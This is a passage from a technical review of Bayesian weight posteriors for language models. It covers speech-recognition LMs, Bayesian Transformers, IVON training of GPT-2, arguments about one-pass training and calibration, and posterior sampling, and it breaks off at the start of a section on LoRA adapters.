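| Transformer, posterior | 3 | 47.0 | 24.4% | 26.9% |
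| Transformer, posterior | 5 | 47.8 | 24.4% | 26.9% |

Changing the seed affected the LSTM's perplexity at least as much as changing the number of draws. The three runs with one draw differ by 3.5 points, so one run each with three and five draws could not reveal a modest benefit from extra draws.

The Transformer's word error barely changed, but its perplexity rose from about 46.2 with one draw to 47.8 with five. This is odd because more draws only make the gradient less noisy. Perhaps the noise helped prevent overfitting, or perhaps the single runs with three and five draws did worse by chance. The results give no sign that one draw was too few.

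However, the experiment tests only part of what training has to learn, because prediction used the means μ and ignored the standard deviations σ. As the worked example of Bayes by Backprop showed, sampling noise affects the gradient for σ far more than the gradient for μ. A model with badly estimated standard deviations could still score well here if its means were good. The results therefore support training with one draw when the user will predict with the mean weights, but they are weak evidence that one draw also learns standard deviations accurate enough for sampling the weights.

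### Which components gained

An LSTM layer has four large weight matrices. One computes the cell input, the new content that the layer may add to its memory. The other three control the gates, which decide how much new content to admit, how much old content to keep and how much to pass on. Each matrix has about 2.1 million weights, so comparing them does not confuse the location of the posterior with its size. These are the development perplexities, against 60.4 for the point estimate:

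| Component with a posterior | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Both layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input gate | 52.1 | 51.4 | – |
| Forget gate | 52.2 | 51.4 | – |
| Output gate | 52.5 | 51.2 | – |
| Cell input | 49.2 | 47.6 | 46.0 |
| All four | 48.2 | 46.9 | 52.1 |

The cell input gained most from a posterior in both layers. In layer 1, however, its lead over the gates is about as large as the difference between seeds; the third seed in the previous table gave 52.7 for the same component. Placing a posterior on every component in both layers lost much of the gain but still did much better than the point estimate.

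Part of the LSTM's improvement does not need a distribution over the weights. Xue and colleagues (2022) also tried maximum a posteriori (MAP) training, which uses the same prior but finds only the single most probable setting of the weights. It lowered perplexity from 60.4 to 52.5, about half of the best posterior's gain in nats. The development word error was 24.7% for ordinary training, 24.5% for MAP and 24.2% for the best posterior. A plain penalty on squared weights reached a perplexity of 53.4. As with the earlier Penn Treebank results, the ordinary LSTM was clearly under-regularised, even with dropout.

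The Transformer left less room for improvement. Each of its layers contains an attention module, which gathers information from earlier words, and a feed-forward module, which then processes each position separately. Both studies put posteriors on the feed-forward modules, starting from the bottom:

| Feed-forward layers with a posterior | Telephone speech, perplexity (2021) | Meetings, development perplexity (2022) | Meetings, development word error (2022) |
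|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.5 | 46.9 | 24.5% |
| 1 | 40.7 | 46.6 | 24.4% |
| 1–2 | 41.1 | 47.1 | 24.4% |
| 1–3 | 42.5 | 47.2 | 24.4% |
| 1–4 | 47.5 | 47.8 | 24.4% |
| 1–5 | 54.2 | 47.9 | 24.6% |
| 1–6 | 74.5 | 49.2 | 24.6% |

In both studies, a posterior on the first layer alone worked best, and results got worse as higher layers were included. The gain is tiny. In the meeting experiments, this arrangement has a perplexity of 46.6 in this comparison, 0.3 points better than the point estimate. The same arrangement has a perplexity of 46.1 to 46.2 in the experiment on draws, so the difference between the two experiments is larger than the gain.

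Putting a posterior on all six layers did far more damage in the 2021 study than in the 2022 one, probably because the prior variance was 1 in 2021 and 0.001 for the 2022 Transformers. With a prior of variance s², the balance between loss and KL penalty from the earlier worked example becomes σ² = w / (h + w/s²), where h is the curvature of the loss and w is the KL weight. For a weight that hardly affects the loss, h is near zero and σ approaches s, which is 1 under the first prior and 0.03 under the second. Most weights in such a network are much smaller than 1, so noise with a standard deviation of 1 would swamp them. The two studies also used different training texts, so this explanation remains untested.

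Xue and colleagues (2021) suggest that the bottom layer gains most because it handles the most varied input, while higher layers are more settled. The evidence is thin. Neither study put a posterior on just one of layers 3 to 6, so the damage may come from the number of random weights rather than their position. The word vectors are even closer to the input, yet a posterior over them raised perplexity on the meetings from 46.9 to 48.1. In the LSTM, the upper layer gained more than the lower one.

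### Letting training choose the components

With eight matrices in the LSTM, there are 256 ways to decide which ones get a posterior, and with six feed-forward modules there are 64. Training every combination would be expensive. Xue and colleagues (2022) instead used a form of neural architecture search, which trains one larger network that contains the alternatives side by side:

1. Give each candidate component two versions, one with point estimates and one with random weights.
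2. Mix the outputs of the two versions. The shares come from two trainable numbers, a_point and a_Bayes, and the Bayesian share is exp(a_Bayes) / (exp(a_point) + exp(a_Bayes)). If a_Bayes is larger by 0.4, the Bayesian version gets 60%.
3. Train these numbers together with the ordinary weights to predict the next word.
4. Keep the version with the larger share in each place, then train the resulting model.

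For the LSTM, the search picked the cell inputs of both layers, which gave the lowest perplexity in the table, 46.0, but a hand-chosen posterior over all of layer 2 had the same word error, 24.2%. For the Transformer, the search picked layers 1 and 2, with a perplexity of 47.1. This was worse than both its second choice, layer 1 alone (46.6), and the ordinary model (46.9). The search found sensible places for a posterior but did not rank them reliably. It also selects only for better next-word prediction inside the mixed network, so it may not find the components whose uncertainty matters most.

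### What the signal-to-noise ratios measure

Xue and colleagues (2022) support the choice of low layers with the signal-to-noise ratio |μ|/σ, the size of a weight's mean divided by its standard deviation. In the Transformer with posteriors on all six feed-forward modules, the median ratios from bottom to top were 3.3, 3.1, 3.9, 4.7, 6.2 and 7.0. The two lowest layers, which the search selected, were therefore the least certain relative to the size of their weights.

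The ratio also rose with the amount of training text:

| Share of the 15 million words | 5% | 10% | 25% | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.1 |
| Transformer | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.1 | 2.0 | 3.3 |

When the size of a weight's mean is 0.3 times its σ, a random draw has the opposite sign from the mean 38% of the time. At a ratio of 1.1 this happens 14% of the time, and at 3.3 almost never. If the means stayed the same and each σ shrank with the square root of the amount of data, 20 times as much text would raise the ratio by a factor of 4.5. It actually rose by a factor of 3.7 for the LSTM and 5.5 for the Transformer.

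This looks like the narrowing that dropout at a fixed rate cannot provide, but the ratio would also rise if the means grew and the standard deviations stayed the same. This is plausible for the Transformer, whose narrow prior keeps every σ below about 0.03. The difference between layers could also be due only to larger weights in the higher layers.

The effect of model size is less regular. Widening the LSTM from 128 to 1,024 units lowered the ratio from 5.1 to 1.1, as expected when more weights share the same data, but at 2,048 units it rose to 2.0. The Transformer's ratio fell from 8.2 to 3.0 and then rose to 3.7 as its feed-forward modules grew from 512 to 8,192 units. These figures do not show whether the uncertainty in the weights improves word probabilities.

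### Does the cost grow exponentially with depth?

Xue and colleagues (2022) give another reason for placing a posterior over only a few components. They argue that if each of L layers draws K samples, the amount of computation grows as K to the power L, so a posterior over many layers soon becomes impossible to compute.

That would be true if the program ran every combination of draws. With five draws in each of six layers, the first layer would produce five outputs, the second would process each of them with five sets of weights, producing 25, and so on up to 15,625 at the top. The program would have to perform 19,530 layer evaluations in total.

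There is no need to evaluate every combination of samples from different layers. Because the approximate posterior treats the layers as independent, one draw from each layer makes one complete set of weights. Five such sets need five passes through six layers, or 30 layer evaluations, and averaging over them gives an unbiased estimate of the same quantity. In general, K samples of an L-layer model need K times L layer evaluations, not K to the power L. In an earlier paper from the same group, Xue and colleagues (2021) correctly state that computation grows linearly with the number of samples. Both studies used K = 1, for which even the exponential formula gives 1 at any depth. Both also trained models with posteriors on all six layers, and the good reason to avoid those models is their higher perplexity.

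### The reported training cost and the first training run

According to the cost table of Xue and colleagues (2022), training with a weight posterior takes 1.02 times as long as ordinary training, and prediction takes the same time. A second method, which also learns a random mixture of activation functions (the nonlinear steps inside the network), takes 1.10 times as long to train, and a third, which adds learned noise to hidden outputs, takes 1.05 times as long. Their text gives an increase of about 5% to 10% across the three methods. The 1.02 figure is plausible, because only one component has random weights, about 2 million in a network with tens of millions of weights.

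These ratios leave out the training of the ordinary network whose converged weights serve as the prior means. In the code that Xue, Hu and colleagues published, the user trains a standard model, copies it into a folder for priors and then fine-tunes the Bayesian version at a lower learning rate. The other weights can start from a half-trained model, which may shorten the second stage. If the second stage were as long as the first, the whole process would take about twice as long as ordinary training. Architecture search adds another run, with both versions of every candidate component in the network.

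Someone who already has a trained model needs to run only the second stage. But for a fair comparison, the ordinary model should get the same extra training at the same low learning rate. MAP training is the closest to such a control because it uses the same prior. It reproduced half of the LSTM's gain in log-likelihood.

Prediction takes little compute partly because it uses the mean weights. With the posterior in the first layer, each draw of the weights would need a full pass through the Transformer.

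### The 12.1% headline

The largest improvement that Xue and colleagues (2022) report is a 12.1% relative reduction in word error, from 10.7% to 9.4%. It comes from a second task, transcribing BBC broadcasts with simulated overlapping speakers, for which the language models had only 2.5 million words of training text. But the comparison is between one LSTM and a mixture of four neural networks, and both systems also include a 4-gram model.

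| Neural models | Average word error |
|---|---|
| LSTM, point estimate | 10.7% |
| Transformer, point estimate | 10.6% |
| LSTM with a weight posterior | 10.4% |
| Transformer with a weight posterior | 10.3% |
| Both point-estimate models | 10.1% |
| Both, plus their MAP versions | 9.9% |
| Both, plus versions with weight posteriors | 9.6% |
| Both, plus versions with random activation functions as well | 9.4% |

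The single models in the table use the components chosen by the search. A weight posterior alone lowered the error by 0.3 points in each network. Combining the two ordinary networks did better, with an error of 10.1%. The fairest comparison for the last two rows is the MAP combination, which also contains four neural networks and has an error of 9.9%. The headline system's error is 0.5 points lower than that (5% relative), and the error of the system with only weight posteriors is 0.3 points lower (3% relative).

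On the meeting recordings, the evaluation error was 26.8% for the two ordinary networks combined, 26.6% with MAP versions added and 26.3% with weight posteriors added. On both tasks, then, adding posteriors reduced error more than adding MAP versions did, but the extra reduction was much less than 12%. Xue and colleagues (2022) tested statistical significance against the point-estimate models, not against the MAP combinations.

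The main result of the 2021 study needs the same correction. Mixing the Bayesian Transformer with the ordinary one gave the largest gain, cutting the error rate from 15.7% to 15.2% on one set of telephone calls. The Bayesian Transformer alone reached 15.4%. Mixing accounts for the other 0.2 points, but without a mixture of two ordinary Transformers for comparison, it is unclear how much of that came from having a second network.

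The result tables in both studies include perplexity and word error but not ECE. Word error depends only on which transcript the recogniser ranks first. If a language model's log-probabilities all doubled, the recogniser could halve the factor it multiplies them by and choose the same transcripts, even though the probabilities would be far too extreme. Perplexity only partly reflects calibration, so these results do not show that the posteriors improved calibration.

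### Adapting to unfamiliar speech

In a test by Xue and colleagues (2021), a posterior helped no more with scarce data than it had with plentiful data, although it should matter most when data are scarce. They adapted a Transformer to recordings of elderly speakers, with only 167,000 words of transcripts. Ordinary fine-tuning gave a perplexity of 14.6 and a word error rate of 30.25%, while Bayesian fine-tuning gave 14.0 and 29.88%. The 0.37-point reduction in word error was statistically significant.

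A later experiment found a bigger effect, on what the model remembered rather than on what it learned. Ugan, Pham and Waibel (2025), in *Bayesian Low-Rank Factorization for Robust Model Adaptation*, fine-tuned Whisper, a large speech recogniser, on conversations that switch between two languages. They put a Gaussian posterior on each weight of a LoRA adapter, with a narrow prior around zero, where the adapter leaves Whisper unchanged. They then measured errors on the new conversations and on separate tests in six languages:

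| New conversations | Method | Error on new conversations | Error on six languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandarin–English | No fine-tuning | 29.4% | 11.1% |
| Mandarin–English | Ordinary adapter | 17.8% | 62.8% |
| Mandarin–English | Adapter with posterior | 21.2% | 11.2% |
| Egyptian Arabic–English | No fine-tuning | 52.8% | 11.1% |
| Egyptian Arabic–English | Ordinary adapter | 34.7% | 33.8% |
| Egyptian Arabic–English | Adapter with posterior | 38.2% | 20.4% |

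The ordinary adapter learned the new conversations better but badly damaged Whisper's other abilities. The adapter with a posterior prevented nearly all of this damage in the Mandarin case and more than half of it in the Arabic case.

Ugan and colleagues also predicted with the mean weights, so the benefit again came from regularisation during training. The prior kept the adapter close to zero. Of its changes to Whisper's weights, 99.7% were smaller than 0.001, compared with 4.1% for an ordinary adapter. A simple penalty on the size of the changes would also push them toward zero, but the researchers compared their method only with the ordinary adapter. They report error rates but no measure of calibration.

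### Posteriors over whole Transformers

Cinquin, Horn and colleagues (2021), in *Pathologies in Priors and Inference for Bayesian Transformers*, did measure calibration, and their results were mostly negative. They trained very small Transformers from scratch and averaged predictions over 10 draws of the weights, or 30 on artificial data. One task was to label each word in English text as a noun, verb or other part of speech, with about 205,000 training words:

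| Method | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 97.1% | 0.030 |
| Average of 30 separately trained networks | 97.1% | 0.026 |
| Gaussian posterior, all weights | 87.1% | 0.052 |
| Gaussian posterior, first attention layer | 95.9% | 0.034 |
| Laplace approximation, all weights | 95.9% | 0.048 |
| Dropout with learned rates | 96.4% | 0.031 |

The Laplace approximation fits a Gaussian around the weights found by ordinary training, using the curvature of the loss at that point. It avoided most of the drop in accuracy but not the drop in calibration. Variational posteriors of other shapes did about as badly as the Gaussian one.

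On handwritten digits, the model with a full Gaussian posterior was right 10% of the time, no better than guessing, while ordinary training reached 98%. The posterior model had failed to learn, as had the Bayesian LSTM on Finnish text.

Cinquin and colleagues attribute at least part of the failure to the prior. They trained 900 ordinary Transformers to see how their weights were distributed, then chose new priors to match. On the labelling task, most of these priors improved the log-likelihood by about 2% or less, far too little to close the gap. No single shape of prior suited every dataset, and performance depended heavily on the prior's width.

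They also object that the priors in the 2021 speech study are not strictly Bayesian, because they were centred on weights from ordinary training. This choice greatly reduces the KL penalty. With a prior variance of 0.001, a weight mean of 0.5 adds 125 nats to the penalty if the prior is centred on zero, and nothing if it is centred on 0.5. The speech models could therefore use a narrow prior, which keeps the noise small, without losing what the ordinary network had learned.

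The positive and negative findings are compatible because they come from different methods. The successful speech models started from trained networks, stayed near them, randomised a few per cent of the weights and predicted without sampling. The failures Cinquin and colleagues reported came from learning a distribution over every weight from scratch. The two lines of work agree where they overlap, in that restricting the posterior to the first layer avoided most of the harm. In the labelling task, though, even the restricted posterior had slightly worse accuracy and calibration than a point estimate.

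### Noise in the hidden values

Cinquin and colleagues got better results by keeping the weights fixed and making the attention shares random, which determine how much each word draws on the other words in the text. With Gaussian noise in the scores used to compute these shares, accuracy on the labelling task was 96.9% and the ECE was 0.027, slightly better calibrated than ordinary training. Xue and colleagues (2022) put noise in the Transformer's hidden outputs, which worsened the development perplexity from 46.9 to at least 48.3 before any mixing with the ordinary Transformer.

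Ruffenach (2026), in *Variational Neurons in Transformers for Language Modeling*, added learned noise to the feed-forward modules of small language models and compared them with a matching ordinary Transformer. With 2,000 examples of creative writing, the noisy model had a perplexity of 198, against 255 for the ordinary model, and an ECE of 0.044, against 0.060. The ordinary model began to overfit earlier, so regularisation may again explain much of the gain. Evaluating the noisy model with its noise on and off would help to separate the effect of regularisation from that of averaging.

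The lowest layer also dominated in a larger experiment with about 20,000 examples, where the model learned to take 91% of its final output from that layer. In one run, the noise in the two upper layers almost vanished and perplexity was 112, slightly better than the 114 in a run that kept the second layer's noise active.

The mutual information between the noise and the next word fell from 0.18 nats with 2,000 training examples to about 0.12 with 20,000. Epistemic uncertainty should fall with more data, but the two models also had different training settings. The network computes the size of the noise from the context, and the noise can reflect real variety in the text as well as uncertainty about the right weights. The fall alone therefore does not show that the model had learned how far its training data determine its predictions.

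## Does a posterior help when a Transformer is pretrained on a large corpus?

Putting a posterior over every weight slightly lowered the perplexity of GPT-2 models pretrained on about 50 billion tokens. The improvement seems to come more from better optimisation than from better use of uncertainty, and the researchers reported no calibration results for these models. Still, the largest model had 773 million weights, and earlier attempts to put posteriors over whole Transformers had mostly failed on models a tiny fraction of that size. There is also an argument that a posterior should neither reduce overfitting nor improve calibration when each text is used only once in training.

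### How IVON gets the variance from the curvature

Shen and colleagues trained the GPT-2 models with IVON (Improved Variational Online Newton). Like Bayes by Backprop, this optimiser learns an independent Gaussian for each weight, but it does not adjust σ by gradient descent. It estimates the curvature of the loss with respect to each weight and calculates σ from that. One training step goes as follows:

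1. Draw the weights θ = μ + σε and compute the gradient ĝ of the minibatch loss at θ.
2. Estimate the curvature from the same draw: ĥ = ĝ · (θ − μ) / σ².
3. Update two running averages, g for the gradient and h for the curvature.
4. Move the mean: μ ← μ − α · (g + δμ) / (h + δ), where α is the learning rate and δ is the weight decay.
5. Set σ = 1 / √(λ(h + δ)), where λ is normally the number of training examples.

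The second step needs no extra pass through the network. Where the loss curves upwards, the gradient is larger above the mean than below it, so ĝ tends to rise with θ − μ. In the worked example for Bayes by Backprop, a weight with μ = 0.5 and σ = 0.1 had a draw of 0.62 and a gradient of 2. The curvature estimate, ĝ(θ − μ)/σ², is then 2 × 0.12 / 0.01 = 24. The opposite draw, 0.38, gives −23.7. The estimates average 0.099 over all draws, which is the true curvature, but a single estimate can be more than 200 times too large.

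IVON therefore averages the estimates over a very long period. In the GPT-2 runs, each new estimate had a weight of 1/100,000, so an estimate of 24 would raise h from 0.0990 to 0.0992.

A run of negative estimates could still push h below zero, leaving σ undefined. To prevent this, IVON adds a small correction when it updates h. If r is the weight of the new estimate and x = r(ĥ − h) / (h + δ), the update multiplies h + δ by 1 + x + x²/2. This factor is at least one half, so h + δ stays positive however negative the estimate is.

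With a standard Gaussian prior, the formula for σ is the same as in the earlier example, σ² = w / (h + w), where the KL weight w is 1/λ. A curvature of h = 0.099 and λ = 1,000 again give σ = 0.1. Bayes by Backprop finds this value through many noisy updates to σ, while IVON calculates it from the averaged curvature.

λ also acts as a temperature, because increasing it narrows the posterior as if there were more data. *Improving LoRA with Variational Learning* (2025), which applies IVON to adapters, sets λ to 500,000 for its smaller datasets, although training processes only 40,000 examples, counting repeats.

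The update to each mean divides by the curvature, whereas Adam divides by the square root of an average squared gradient. For GPT-2, Shen and colleagues limited the resulting ratio to between −0.001 and 0.001 to keep training stable. At the smallest model's initial learning rate of 0.3, each mean could move by at most 0.0003 per step. When a weight's ratio reaches the limit, the curvature affects σ but not the size of the step.

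The amount of starting noise strongly affects accuracy. In a small image classifier trained with IVON, a starting curvature of 0.001 gave a σ of about 0.13, and accuracy was 10%, no better than guessing. Raising the starting curvature to 0.5 reduced σ to about 0.006 and increased accuracy to 92.7%. Bayes by Backprop, started with the same low noise, reached 91.1%, with an ECE of 0.053 compared with 0.008 for IVON. Too much starting noise may therefore explain some of the earlier failures, but IVON still did better than Bayes by Backprop when both started with the same noise.

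### GPT-2 on 50 billion tokens

Shen and colleagues trained each model for 100,000 steps, on 49.2 billion tokens in total. They compared IVON with AdamW, a version of Adam with a separate weight decay that is a standard choice for Transformers:

| Weights | Perplexity, AdamW | Perplexity, IVON | Reduction in loss (nats) | Training time, AdamW and IVON |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 18.1 | 17.9 | 0.011 | 15.0 and 18.5 hours |
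| 355 million | 14.5 | 14.1 | 0.028 | 37.5 and 44.7 hours |
| 773 million | 13.0 | 12.6 | 0.031 | – |

The gain did not shrink as the models grew. Shen and colleagues describe their method as needing nearly the same compute as AdamW, but the measured times were 23% and 19% longer. They suggest that unoptimised code and weight sampling caused the difference. Memory use rose from 21.8 to 23.2 gigabytes for the smallest model and from 23.7 to 27.7 for the middle one.

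Both optimisers ran for the same number of steps, so the comparison does not show what AdamW would have achieved with a fifth more training time. Shen and colleagues also tuned the two differently, choosing IVON's settings by a search on a smaller model and taking most of AdamW's from earlier work.

*SVRG and Beyond via Posterior Correction* (Daheim, Möllenhoff and colleagues, 2025) repeated the smallest experiment and got 18.4 with AdamW and 18.0 with IVON. The two papers share several authors, so this is not an independent replication. AdamW's result differs by 0.3 between the papers, which is more than the original gap of 0.2 between AdamW and IVON. IVON did better in all four comparisons, so it probably has a small advantage, but the size of that advantage at 125 million weights is uncertain.

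The later paper also tried to reduce the noise in IVON's gradients. From halfway through training, the program occasionally computed a gradient on a batch ten times the usual size and used it to correct the gradients from the minibatches that followed. Perplexity fell to 17.4, but the method needed more gradient computation, and tripling IVON's batch size gave similar results for the same compute. In a further test, the researchers continued training a GPT-2 model on a billion tokens of educational web text. IVON performed poorly at larger learning rates, and the correction helped to stabilise it.

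The original GPT-2 runs used one Monte Carlo sample during training. If each of the eight GPUs sampled its own weights, as in the same paper's ImageNet runs, every step averaged over eight samples.

Averaging over the posterior gave GPT-2 better perplexity than the mean weights only with more than eight draws. If the two are equally good at about eight draws, the 1/K rule implies that the mean weights lose roughly an eighth as much as a single draw does, relative to the full posterior average. Averaging four draws would therefore take four times the computation of using the mean weights and give slightly worse predictions.

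### Calibration results for images and small text classifiers

Shen and colleagues say that IVON's predictive uncertainty is better than Adam's, but for GPT-2 they report only perplexity and training loss. Their ECE figures come from image classifiers and from recurrent text classifiers with 2 million weights. Plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) was the stronger baseline on these tasks:

| Task | ECE, SGD | ECE, IVON with mean weights | ECE, IVON with 64 draws |
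|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs (ImageNet) | 0.038 | 0.035 | 0.022 |
| News topics | 0.055 | 0.017 | 0.014 |
| Film reviews | 0.065 | 0.061 | 0.065 |
| Grammatical sentences | 0.060 | 0.030 | 0.029 |

Averaging over draws gave most of the improvement on photographs, but on text the mean weights gave nearly all of it, and averaging lowered accuracy on the film reviews from 89.6% to 87.7%. The grammar result is probably worthless, because IVON's accuracy was 68.54% in every run, which suggests that the network gave the same answer to every sentence. Its calibration would then be as uninformative as that of a language model that ignores the context.

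IVON seems to have improved GPT-2 because its curvature estimate helped the optimiser find better weights. A method that limits overfitting usually fits the training text less closely and gains on new text, but GPT-2's training loss with IVON was equal to or lower than with AdamW. In the small recurrent language models, the posterior had helped as a regulariser.

### Why one pass through the data might be enough

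Aitchison (2024), in *Why you don't overfit, and don't need Bayes*, argues that a posterior should not improve calibration or reduce overfitting if training uses each example only once. Aitchison reasons that a model trained many times on the same text minimises its loss on that particular text. This loss is lowest when the model gives probability 1 to the word that followed each context in the corpus, even where other words could have followed. A flexible network moves towards that solution and becomes overconfident.

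The loss that matters is the average over new text from the same source:

L(θ) = −E_new text[ log p(y | x, θ) ]

Nobody knows the source exactly, so the Bayesian approach averages this loss over the sources that are plausible given the training data. The Bayesian model average is the prediction that minimises this averaged loss. In this sense, Bayesian prediction aims for low loss on new text using only the training data.

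In a single pass over the corpus, each minibatch is text the weights have not been fitted to, so on average its gradient equals the gradient of L(θ), the expected loss on new text. Ordinary training therefore already minimises that loss, and Aitchison concludes that the extra computation a posterior requires is hard to justify in pretraining. As evidence, Aitchison cites the pretrained version of GPT-4, whose next-token probabilities were well calibrated.

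This conclusion also fits the finding by Nakkiran and colleagues that purely pretrained models are well calibrated without any posterior. However, calibration is only part of the loss, so better optimisation could still improve perplexity. Aitchison expects fast optimisers with Bayesian roots, such as IVON, to become more useful when each example appears only once.

### Where the one-pass argument stops

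Aitchison's argument does not cover training that repeats data. The GPT-2 models trained on their corpus several times, so their lower perplexity does not contradict it. Data can also repeat within a single pass. If hundreds of websites carry the same article, the model has already trained on it before it reaches the second copy, so the gradient from that copy no longer represents new text.

Rare subjects raise a different difficulty, because an unbiased gradient shows where training is heading but not how far it will get before the data run out. Suppose a context occurs only twice in the corpus, followed by "door" both times. If all frequencies of "door" were equally plausible beforehand, Bayes' rule gives "door" a probability of 0.75 the next time. A model with one trainable score for this context, which the logistic function turns into a probability, can give a different answer. If the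 probability starts at 0.5 and the model learns from the two cases in a single pass, the probability ends at 0.71 with a learning rate of 1 and at 0.99 with a learning rate of 10.

Both versions follow unbiased gradients without repeating data, but the second is badly overconfident. Aitchison assumes a sufficiently small learning rate, which rules this case out only if there is also enough data to reach a good solution. In a real language model, similar contexts share weights and so provide evidence about one another, so the risk of overconfidence should be greatest for subjects that resemble little else in the corpus. Good average calibration could hide this overconfidence because such subjects make up a small share of the test text.

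The argument doesn't cover unfamiliar inputs. The loss L(θ) is an average over contexts from the training source, so a low value guarantees nothing about contexts that this source rarely or never produces. In *Position*, Sommer and Rügamer (2026) cite an experiment by Duffield and colleagues that sampled 218 million of Llama 3's 8 billion weights during fine-tuning. A text unlike the training data got a higher uncertainty score than a familiar one 80% of the time with ordinary training and 95% of the time with sampled weights. But the loss on English rose from 4.20 to 4.40, which is an increase of about 22% in perplexity if the losses are in nats.

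Fine-tuning after pretraining often passes over a small dataset several times, which brings back the risk of overfitting. Preference training has an additional problem, because its objective is no longer the probability of new text. This fits the earlier findings that models are markedly miscalibrated after Direct Preference Optimization and that next-word probabilities are largely uninformative after instruction tuning.

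These measurements come from models with point estimates, and they do not strongly support using a posterior to fix miscalibration. A posterior represents uncertainty about which weights best fit the training objective. If that objective rewards overconfident answers, every draw of the weights will tend to be overconfident, and averaging the draws cannot remove their shared error. A posterior is more likely to help when the miscalibration comes from overfitting a small dataset.

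### Small Transformers trained on repeated data

Two studies from 2026 trained small Transformers on repeated data, where Aitchison's argument leaves room for a benefit. The first is the study by Ruffenach of learned noise in the hidden values, where the noisy model did better on both measures with 2,000 examples. A matched comparison with about ten times as many examples gave a less favourable result:

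| Examples | Perplexity, ordinary | Perplexity, noisy | ECE, ordinary | ECE, noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 255 | 198 | 0.060 | 0.044 |
| About 19,900 | 119 | 105 | 0.035 | 0.051 |

The advantage in loss fell from 0.25 to 0.12 nats per token, and the ordinary model became the better calibrated one. In the larger experiment, the ordinary model did best after three of the five passes and then overfitted, while the noisy model improved until the end. One would expect this if the noise mainly works as a regulariser, but two dataset sizes are too few to establish a trend.

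The second study used a posterior over the weights themselves. Qchohi and Rossi (2026), in *A Bayesian Perspective on the Role of Epistemic Uncertainty for Delayed Generalization*, trained a six-layer Transformer on arithmetic puzzles. Each puzzle has a hidden rule in which z is the remainder when ax + by is divided by 29. The model has to work out the rule from up to 32 solved examples in its context, then predict z for a new pair of numbers. Learning a task this way, with no change to the weights, is called in-context learning.

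Transformers trained on such puzzles often memorise their training tasks first and learn to solve new ones only much later, sometimes suddenly. Researchers call this delayed jump grokking. Qchohi and Rossi wanted to know whether epistemic uncertainty would reveal the jump without testing the model against correct answers.

They trained with IVON, using one Monte Carlo sample per step, and predicted with 16 or 64 draws of the weights. By the earlier rule, 16 draws underestimate the disagreement between weight settings by about a sixteenth, so either number is enough to measure it. For comparison, they also trained ordinary networks with AdamW and fitted a Laplace approximation to the last layer.

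With few training tasks, the models failed on new tasks, and most of their uncertainty was epistemic. With 256 or 512 training tasks, accuracy on new tasks rose and epistemic uncertainty dropped sharply. The last-layer Laplace approximation, a quite different method, showed the same drop. One draw per training step was therefore enough for IVON's uncertainty to follow the same broad pattern as Laplace's. The speech-recognition studies left this open because they trained with one draw but ignored σ in prediction, whereas the predictions here depended on σ. The similar pattern does not show that the values of σ were accurate.

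On the hardest test, which combined new tasks with new pairs of numbers, the Laplace models succeeded over a wider range of training conditions than the IVON models. This is weak evidence about the two posteriors, because the Laplace approximation starts from a network that AdamW has already trained. The advantage mainly reflects how well AdamW did on this problem compared with IVON.

The puzzles also show that dividing uncertainty into aleatoric and epistemic parts can easily mislead. Two solved examples normally determine a and b exactly, so with the right weights almost no uncertainty should remain after them. In the experiment, the aleatoric part fell as the number of examples grew, but it levelled off and stayed high in many models even with 32 examples. At least some of it must have come from a failure, shared by all the draws, to work out the rule. The decomposition treats such a failure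 as chance in the data, although better weights would remove it.

Epistemic uncertainty also behaved unexpectedly, rising as the model saw more examples and then falling. When Qchohi and Rossi replaced some answers in the context with random numbers, both kinds of uncertainty increased, although one might expect random answers to affect mainly one of them. A user who sees high epistemic uncertainty on a prompt with examples therefore cannot tell whether the model lacks training or the examples are faulty.

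### The case for sampling, and its limits for text

Sommer and Rügamer argue that researchers should stop refining simple approximations such as independent Gaussians and sample the posterior directly. Samplers in the Langevin family can capture correlations between weights without assuming that the posterior has a particular shape. They contend that sampling is no longer too slow, because it now takes about as long as ordinary training.

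Even with that parity, sampling roughly doubles the total time, because the samplers they favour start from a network that ordinary training has already produced. They compared running times on a small regression network with three layers of 16 units. Their other examples go up to an image classifier with 73 million weights, plus the partial sampling of Llama 3, where the English loss got worse.

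*Can Microcanonical Langevin Dynamics Leverage Mini-Batch Gradient Noise?* (Sommer, Diao and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on language-model perplexity, using a Transformer with 10.8 million weights and a Shakespeare corpus. A new sampler reached a lower perplexity than an ensemble of ordinarily trained networks at every starting step size tested, over a range of four orders of magnitude. An established sampler failed badly when the step size was wrong. The network had only about a seventieth as many weights as the largest GPT-2 model discussed above, so the result may not carry over to pretraining on a large corpus.

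The new sampler relies on the randomness in minibatch gradients and adds no noise of its own. The weights move at a constant speed, and the gradients change only their direction. Minibatch noise is much stronger for some weights than for others, which would distort the samples, so the sampler rescales the gradients to even out the noise. It also cancels steps with unusually large numerical error, roughly the worst 2%.

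Even if training took little compute, predicting with the samples would take up to 1,000 times as much compute as predicting with a single network, according to Sommer and Rügamer. Storage also grows with the number of samples. A thousand samples of the largest GPT-2 model above would take about 3.1 terabytes at four bytes per weight, whereas IVON's means and standard deviations take 6.2 gigabytes. Sommer and Rügamer recommend keeping the samples on disk and then compressing them into a smaller set that gives similar predictions. They consider finding better ways to do this a main task for future research.

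Sommer and Rügamer say the exact benefits of epistemic uncertainty "are still unclear" for open-ended text generation. Much of the variety in such text is aleatoric. They see a stronger case where a language model has to choose from a fixed set of answers, as in sorting requests by urgency or supporting a medical diagnosis. For these uses, they suggest keeping the pretrained weights fixed and sampling only a small part of the network, such as an adapter.

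## Does a posterior over fine-tuning adapters improve calibration?

A posterior over a LoRA adapter improves calibration on multiple-choice questions. For models of about 7 billion parameters, it typically cuts the calibration error of ordinary fine-tuning by half or more, if predictions are averaged over several draws of the weights. The benefit shrinks with larger models and larger training sets, and simpler corrections sometimes work as well. Researchers have hardly tested whether it helps with long answers.

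### Nearly certain after 640 examples

Samplawski, Cobb and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Language Models*, fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on the small version of WinoGrande, where the model chooses between two words to fill a gap in a sentence. Training took 5,000 steps with four examples each, so it went through the 640 training examples about 31 times. The ordinary adapter then answered 70.8% of the test questions correctly, with an ECE of 28.2%. If it was overconfident in every bin, its mean confidence was 99%, the sum of those two figures.

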